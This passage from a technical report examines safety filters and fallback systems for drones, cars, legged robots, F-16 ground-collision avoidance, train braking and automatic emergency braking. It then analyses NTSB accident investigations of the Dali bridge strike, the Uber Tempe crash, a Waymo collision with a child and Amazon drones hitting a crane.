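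Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) assumed a controller that is already safe in a small region and a limit on how sharply the machine's behaviour can change from one state to the next. Measurements inside the region then provide information about states just outside it, so the method can expand the region step by step. Krasowski and colleagues class the resulting guarantee as probabilistic. Dalal and colleagues object that the method needs knowledge of the specific system, and that any such limit for a neural network may be too loose to be useful.

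| What the designer knows beforehand | What it guarantees during learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| One-step data and a chosen margin | Nothing beyond the conditions tested |
| Probabilities for how the surroundings behave | A chosen probability of being able to return, if the probabilities are right |
| A safe starting controller and a limit on sharp changes | Safety with high probability |
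| Several models, at least one of them correct | Safety under the correct model |
| One model with bounded errors | Safety against every error within the bounds |

The fifth row describes a shield by Fulton and Platzer that permits only actions that a machine-checked proof has shown to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues include it in their survey. The last row covers most other shields, including the one in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. That shield combines an approximate model with reachability analysis and works with any learning algorithm.

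Learning the border from data takes many samples. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as an obstacle when the number of attempts is limited. Researchers therefore usually train the agent in a simulator, where it can crash without damage. The simulator then serves as the prior knowledge, and its errors carry over to the real machine.

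## Tests on real machines and the record in service

Trials on real machines show whether a safety filter's margins cover the differences between the machine and its model.

### Safety filters on drones, cars and legged robots

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, put a geofence on a piloted racing drone. A geofence is a boundary, stored in software, that an aircraft may not cross. The fallback is to stop and hover, and a 10-gram microcontroller simulates it 400 times a second to find h_I, the smallest margin along the simulated path. This processor is too slow for the quadratic program of a backup barrier filter, so the filter blends the pilot's command with the fallback:

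u = λu_pilot + (1 − λ)u_backup, where λ = 1 − e^(−βh_I/v).

Here v is the speed towards the boundary and β is a tuning constant. Far from the boundary, λ is close to 1 and the pilot has almost full control. When h_I falls to zero, only the fallback controls the aircraft, so the usual proof for fallback manoeuvres still applies.

In one test, the pilot flew towards the boundary at 104 km/h and tried to cross it. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, an average deceleration of more than 3 g. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone reached 60 km/h on the way down and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. In each of four more flights, it met the boundary two to four times and never crossed it.

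The simulated drone had fallen faster, at 70 km/h, because the model left out air resistance. That error was harmless, since drag helps a falling drone slow down. Leaving out the delay in the drone's response to turning commands could have been dangerous, but Singletary and colleagues had included it in the model.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter on a full-size electric car. The filter's network estimates the reachability value function from the car's state, the shape of the track and the assumed tyre grip. A professional driver tried to leave a corridor 6.8 metres wide on dry tarmac, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations of almost 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the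 driver. The car stayed inside the corridor in every session, but the safety constraint covered only its centre of gravity, so the wheels on one side could cross the line without a violation.

The car's measured acceleration differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter wrong values for the grip. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92, the car stayed inside the corridor when the filter was set to values from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the corridor in about 40 per cent of runs, and an error of 0.30 did so in about 90 per cent. Assuming too little grip in a bend can produce commands that carry the car off the track, whereas assuming too little braking force in front of a wall only makes the car stop early.

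Legged robots strained a more basic assumption. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid, which had to dodge them using only their own laser scanners. They compared a planner that looks ahead, a barrier filter that corrects each command, and the two in series. The table shows how often the robot avoided every ball:

| Test | Planner | Barrier filter | Both |
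|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Four legs, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Four legs, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Four legs, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The filters treat the robot as if it could change its velocity instantly. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the barrier filter's failures partly to this model, which ignores the limits on the robot's inputs, so a fast ball can require a dodge that the legs cannot make. Their safety theorem leaves out inertia by assuming that the robot tracks the commanded velocity accurately. If each test had ten trials, as the round percentages suggest, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

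*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* tested a four-legged robot on a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp at 1 m/s. With a filter that ignored disturbances, the robot consistently slid out of the safe set. A filter that allowed for them succeeded in four runs out of five. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew down a cluttered hallway at 1 m/s without violating its original constraints, although its barrier function dipped slightly below zero. The paper attributes the dip to modelling errors and changing observations. The drone ended the flight stuck in a dead end, hovering safely.

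### How Auto GCAS recovers a jet

The US Air Force has used one fallback filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then took over, and the F-16 rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off.

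*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system continuously predicts what would happen if it started its escape manoeuvre now. The computer models a short delay in which the jet continues its current motion, then a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. It scans a digital terrain map around the predicted path and keeps the highest point in each band of distance. If the path would come too close to the resulting terrain profile, allowing for errors, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

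The height this takes follows from the equations of motion. While a jet at a steady speed v pulls n times gravity, its dive angle γ shrinks at the rate g(n − cos γ)/v, and it loses height at the rate v sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating until the jet is level gives a height loss of

(v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

A 5 g pull out of a 60° dive at 200 m/s needs about 480 metres of height. Each second of delay or rolling before the pull adds 173 metres. The height needed for the pull grows with the square of the speed, like the car's stopping distance.

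During development, an experimental F-16 made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years with more than 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995, the system prevented the loss of that aircraft. For the production version, the test team flew dives of up to 90°, upright and inverted, over smooth and mountainous ground. They measured risk by the available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. The first runs left at least 4 seconds, and the team later reduced this minimum to 3, 2 and finally 1.5. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the end of testing in 2010.

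### Between a nuisance and a crash

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed these systems' poor record mainly on unnecessary warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore.

An automatic system that intervenes too early causes a worse problem, because it takes control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the designers determined what counts as too early. Pilots flew at terrain, pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment when an automatic recovery stops being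 a nuisance and the last moment when it can still clear the ground.

Errors in the jet's position, the terrain map and the autopilot all have to fit within this margin. In the example dive, the jet loses 87 metres of height in half a second. A stronger manoeuvre lets the system wait longer before it intervenes. At 2 g instead of 5, the same jet would need about 1,660 metres to level out.

Ordinary autopilots generally command less than 2 g, which makes the method harder to use on light aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, propose a way to get civil approval and report early flight data suggesting that having several escape paths can make up for weaker manoeuvres. The system can then wait to intervene until the last path is about to become unusable.

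The fighter system's three requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. It does not act unless its manoeuvre is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. These priorities are sensible for a combat aircraft, but they rule out a guarantee that the jet will never hit the ground.

Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, to which the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The laboratory has developed a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions, but said that the lack of a suitable data link between aircraft was holding it up. An F-16 with a failed engine may be unable to complete the recovery climb, and one that is out of control may be unable to start the roll. Auto GCAS cannot detect a mast that is missing from its terrain map, and pilots can switch the system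 off.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses to the same cause, while the laboratory attributes roughly half.

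In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch announced that Israel's F-16s would soon receive the system too, under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). She repeated the figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 jets saved.

Taiwan approved the system in 2019, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need new computers before it can be installed. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026) reports that completion has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028. After an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force asked the US Air Force to speed up the work. The Americans released new flight software for testing in July and began delivering the conversion kits.

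Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when a jet is seconds from the ground and its pilot is unconscious. Even then, the instructor in Shapiro's account could not tell at first whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft, and found out from the cockpit recording. In a save that Lockheed Martin describes, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. Without the system, that student might still have woken and pulled up, though probably too late.

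The count also leaves out how many hours the fitted jets flew and how many of them hit the ground anyway. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, found that the study that had helped to halt the programme in the 1990s had also left out flying hours. When he added them to the accident reports, the case for the system became clear. The best evidence for it today would be a comparison of ground-collision rates per flying hour with and without the system. The widely quoted claim that it prevents 98 per cent of such accidents is a design figure based on past accidents, not a rate measured in service.

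If all 1,670 recoveries succeeded, the flight tests support a narrower claim, that the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for dives like those tested. They provide much less evidence about harmful interventions in normal flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a total of 141 flight hours, which could show only that such interventions occur less than about once in 47 hours. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 flight hours without one. Six hundred jets that each fly 250 hours a year would accumulate those hours in two years.

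Pilots may also change how they fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much could fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The pilot's display has arrows that move closer together as a recovery approaches. These help pilots anticipate the recovery, but they also show how much lower a pilot can go. The 98 per cent figure is based on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before.

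### Trains that brake before the limit

A train driver has no reason to approach the end of the permitted track at full speed, so an automatic system can intervene much earlier on a train than on a fighter jet. Under the European Train Control System, whose rules were the subject of earlier proofs, the onboard computer works backwards from the point the train must not pass to calculate a braking curve. The curve gives the highest speed at each position from which the emergency brake can still stop the train before that point.

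A train at 160 km/h with a reliable deceleration of 0.8 m/s² needs 1,235 metres to stop. If the brakes take the equivalent of 3 seconds to act, it needs another 133 metres. The computer also allows for errors in measured speed and position. The driver sees a lower permitted speed and normally brakes to stay below it. If the train exceeds that speed, the driver gets a warning, and the computer applies the brakes if the speed rises further.

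The deceleration used in this calculation is deliberately lower than the train usually achieves. For trains with measured brakes, the railway chooses a confidence level, from 50 per cent up to 99.9999999 per cent, that the emergency brake will deliver at least the assumed deceleration on dry rails. A separate factor allows for wet rails. The guarantee is therefore partly probabilistic, and more confidence requires earlier braking and longer gaps between trains.

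The system can still fail to stop a train in time when grip is poor. If leaves on the rails limit the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the same train needs 1,975 metres to stop, not counting the delay. The system also cannot stop a train for a car that drives onto a level crossing at the last moment. US railways finished installing a comparable system, positive train control, on about 57,500 miles of track at the end of 2020. Collisions between trains were already rare by then, so measuring the effect precisely will take many years of traffic.

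### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Cars have no reserved track, and drivers often pass close to things at speed. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to monitor the road and brakes if a collision seems imminent. Its designers, like those of Auto GCAS, must balance the risk of intervening too late against the risk of intervening unnecessarily.

Suppose a driver can avoid a stationary car by accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² until they have moved 2 metres, which takes 0.9 seconds. To stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at v m/s has to start v/16 seconds before it would hit. Below about 14 m/s (51 km/h), this is less than 0.9 seconds, so an automatic braking system can wait until the driver can no longer swerve clear and still prevent the collision. At higher speeds, it has to start braking while the driver might still be about to steer round the car.

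If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and doesn't brake until its last chance to swerve, it starts braking 18 metres from the wall and hits it at almost 11 m/s. The crash is serious, but braking has removed more than two thirds of the car's kinetic energy.

The European Union has required automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles ahead on all new cars since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. In the tests of UN Regulation 152, a car approaching a stationary car at about 40 km/h must avoid hitting it, but a car approaching at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h. The regulation also includes a warning against false braking that would encourage drivers to switch the system off.

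The US rule, as NHTSA issued it in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029, is stricter. On a dry test track, the car must stop without touching a stationary car from up to 80 km/h, or from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. From 80 km/h, it has to start full braking 1.4 seconds before it would hit the other car, half a second before the last moment when swerving could avoid the collision. Carmakers objected that this would cause unnecessary braking, and their trade association challenged the rule in court. The tests also include a steel plate in the road and a gap between parked cars, and the car must not brake hard for either.

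Neither rule guarantees that a car will avoid a collision outside the test conditions. Regulators accept this because the same driver would otherwise have no such system, and a device that prevents half of a common type of crash still saves many lives. NHTSA estimated that its rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The constant braking required for a worst-case guarantee could also cause rear-end collisions. LeClair and colleagues argue similarly that regulators can accept a small risk of an aircraft system causing an accident if it usually acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

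The record supports this reasoning for collisions with the car ahead. Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the car in front half as often as cars without them. A 2025 study by US carmakers and NHTSA found 46 per cent fewer of these crashes for cars from the model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent fewer for 2021 to 2023. The reductions for pedestrian crashes are smaller. In 2022 Cicchino found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, but no reduction on unlit roads at night, and the 2025 study found only 9 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

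These figures compare crash rates across large numbers of cars, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement about whether the system prevented a particular crash. They also include the effect of any change in how people drive, which can cancel a safety gain. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers found that their drivers drove less carefully. Anti-lock brakes help in every hard stop, so drivers learn what risks they can take. Most drivers rarely feel emergency braking activate, which may be one reason its benefit has lasted.

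## What accident investigations show

Crash rates like those for emergency braking show how much a system helps on average, but not why it fails. The best sources on why systems fail are the reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which sometimes give a machine's distance and speed second by second. Readers can use these figures to estimate when the machine entered an unrecoverable state and to identify which assumption behind a guarantee was false by then.

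### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali*, 300 metres long and displacing 112,000 tonnes, lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers on it. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the power loss began with a loose wire, whose label had kept it from going fully into its terminal. When the connection broke, a circuit breaker opened, stopping all three steering pumps and the engine's cooling pumps. The engine shut down eight seconds later.

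| Time before impact | Distance to the pier | Speed | Deceleration needed to stop in time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 9 s | 975 m | 4.6 m/s | 0.011 m/s² | First blackout |
| 3 min 10 s | 741 m | 4.4 m/s | 0.013 m/s² | Rudder works again, engine still off |
| 2 min 7 s | 457 m | 4.1 m/s | 0.018 m/s² | Pilot orders the anchor dropped; second blackout 2 s later |
| 1 min 23 s | 286 m | 3.9 m/s | 0.026 m/s² | Bow thruster does not respond |
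| 59 s | 200 m | 3.7 m/s | 0.034 m/s² | Bow leaves the channel and touches mud |
| 0 | 0 | 3.3 m/s | | Impact |

Without its engine, the ship slowed at an average of 0.005 m/s², about 1/1,500 of the braking deceleration of the car in the running example. At that rate, it would have needed 2 kilometres to stop from its speed at the first blackout. The actual distance would have been longer, because drag weakens as a ship slows down.

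But instead of stopping, the *Dali* only needed to pass between two piers, and it could have done so without power if it had coasted straight ahead, like a spacecraft on a passively safe approach. However, the power failed just where a side channel opened to starboard. According to the NTSB, the water between the hull and the shallow bank on the port side then pushed the bow to starboard. Eighty-three seconds before impact, the ship's course was 13° off the line of the channel. It was moving sideways at almost 0.9 m/s, enough to carry it about 70 metres in that time.

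The blackout immediately shrank the set of recoverable states, even though it did not change the ship's position or speed. Similarly, if the car in the running example were 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and its brakes suddenly weakened to 2 m/s², it would need 100 metres to stop. The state therefore includes the condition of the actuators, which the crew did not know. Sixteen seconds after the blackout, the second mate told the pilot that the ship had steering, although none of the steering pumps had power.

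The crew restored power after 58 seconds, which the NTSB considers timely. But a rudder at low speed relies on the stream of water from the propeller, and the engine was still off. The tug that answered the pilot's call was 16 minutes away. The bow thruster had not restarted, and it was ineffective above 5 knots (2.6 m/s) anyway. The NTSB thinks that even if the crew had dropped the anchor as soon as the pilot ordered it, there was probably too little distance left for it to slow or turn the ship enough.

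The ship was therefore very probably unrecoverable by the time it was 457 metres from the pier. It is harder to tell whether it was already unrecoverable at 741 metres, when rudder control returned. The pilot first ordered 20° of rudder, then the full angle 71 seconds later. The ship stopped turning towards the pier only 20 seconds before impact.

Several backups could have made a difference:

- The engine's automatic shutdown protected it from running without cooling water. Otherwise, it would have kept turning the propeller until the second blackout or until it ran out of fuel. As with a humanoid's emergency stop, stopping was safe for the component but not for the whole machine.
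- A spare transformer would have restored power after 10 seconds instead of 58, but the crew had left its breaker in manual mode.
- The emergency generator took 70 seconds to supply power, although the rules allow only 45. Even 45 seconds without steering would have cost the *Dali* about 200 metres.
- The crew were supplying the generators with fuel through a pump that did not restart by itself. The generators ran short of fuel, which caused the second blackout.

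A guarantee against hitting a pier would have required propulsion and steering that keep working during a blackout, or a suitable tug already beside the ship. A lower speed alone would not have been enough, because a blackout can also happen 100 metres from a pier. The NTSB recommended that the US Coast Guard study ways for large single-engine ships to keep propulsion and steering in confined waters.

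Closing the bridge could still reduce the harm after the collision became unavoidable. As soon as power returned, the pilot phoned to have the bridge closed. Police stopped the traffic 47 seconds before impact, and no vehicles were driving across when the bridge fell. The police did not have time to warn the road workers.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at almost exactly 20 m/s, the speed of the car in this report's running example. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the system perceived. The distances below follow from the speeds in that list.

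| Time before impact | Distance | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 80 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
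| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore interpreted a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were stationary or staying in another lane.

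The sensors detected the woman at 108 metres, when a deceleration of less than 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its deceleration by up to 5 m/s² each second. With these limits, the formula for braking that builds up gradually gives a stopping distance of 42 metres. The car was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the system still classified her as a cyclist in the next lane.

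Police calculated that the tyres would have allowed harder braking on that road, at 0.92 g (9 m/s²). The system recognised the emergency when the car was 22 metres away. If the brakes had reached that deceleration instantly, the car could still have stopped with about a metre to spare, but the system was designed to wait one second before braking.

Uber had added this one-second delay because it feared false alarms, the same concern that shaped Auto GCAS. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. When the delay ended, the car was about 4 metres from the woman. The system was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

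The delay was not the only problem in that last second. If we assume that she was still in the car's path when it reached her, the impact speeds would have been roughly:

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Immediate braking within the system's limits | 15.5 m/s |
| Immediate braking at up to 9 m/s², reached after half a second | 7.5 m/s |

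Removing the delay would have achieved little unless the designers had also let the braking increase faster.

Slowing down would also have given the woman more time to get out of the way. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of her movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It prevented the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

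The test car had this emergency braking system, an independently designed safety filter, but it switched off whenever Uber's developmental controller was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

Uber relied on the operator as the fallback instead. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The alarm came too late to help, because a driver who takes a second to react needs about 45 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

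Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car was more than 75 metres away at that point, so even gentle braking would have been enough to prevent the collision.

### A child and a crane

In the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, the automated Waymo car apparently responded quickly and braked hard. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the child had got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly through the gap in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone.

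The report gives no second-by-second timeline, but according to Waymo the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it reached the child. Under constant braking, the distance this takes is proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while the distance needed to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15², or 225. At any given braking rate, a car travelling at 15 mph that started to brake at the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached the child.

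The US road-safety regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. This concerns the car's speed before the child appeared, when a lower speed was still an option.

Inertia mattered much less when two Amazon delivery drones hit the same stationary crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The crane had been standing since at least 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The NTSB (2025) puts the second collision at about 9:58.

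A drone that can hover should be able to stop or turn away from a crane that is in its model of the environment. These drones were flying in an area where the crane had been for almost two hours, and a second collision still followed nine minutes after the first. A correct stopping distance does not help if the obstacle is missing from the filter's model.

### Which assumptions failed

| | Dali | Tempe | Santa Monica | Tolleson |
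|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator strength | No propulsion, and at first no steering | Software limited the braking | No known fault | No known fault |
| Perception | Crew believed they had steering | Classification kept changing | Queuing cars hid the child | Drones did not avoid a visible crane |
| Delay | Slow or manual backups | One-second pause, distracted operator | Unknown | First collision did not stop the second flight |
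| Behaviour of others | Not a factor | Pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk | Child ran into the road | Someone had put up a crane |

Most of these failures fall outside the disturbances that engineers usually allow for in a guarantee. Allowing for a damp road, for example, adds only about 8 metres to the example car's stopping distance. The Uber car had more than 60 metres to spare when it first detected the woman, but it did not use any of that distance because it predicted her path incorrectly. On the *Dali*, no plausible allowance for weak propulsion would have covered a complete loss of propulsion.

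A guarantee covers such events only if it includes them as separate cases, such as "the engine stops" or "this object may move in any direction". The machine must then stay in states from which it could recover if one of them happened. This can be as restrictive as allowing for a pedestrian in every doorway.

The accidents also show that a fallback must itself be guaranteed to work quickly enough. The *Dali* had spare equipment and the Uber car had a human operator, but neither responded in time.

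### What case reports cannot count

Accident reports don't show how often such failures occur, because investigators choose cases for their severity or for what might be learned from them. By April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed and two ongoing investigations. Failures without consequences rarely get their own report. The *Dali* had also lost power twice in port the day before the accident, and the public knows about those blackouts only because the accident followed.

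Even when the number of trips is known, a single accident is not enough to estimate the rate precisely. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. This range also doesn't account for our having picked the route because of the crash. For Santa Monica, KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records. Turning that count into a rate would require knowing how often the cars drive past children.

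A reconstruction can provide good evidence that a particular filter would have prevented a particular crash, as Volvo's simulation does for Tempe. It can't show how often the filter would help, because it leaves out the trips on which the filter would have intervened needlessly. If a filter had braked hard unnecessarily on one trip in a hundred, it would have done so 500 times on the Tempe route alone, and other drivers might not have stopped in time. Before the fatal crash, Uber's automated test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.
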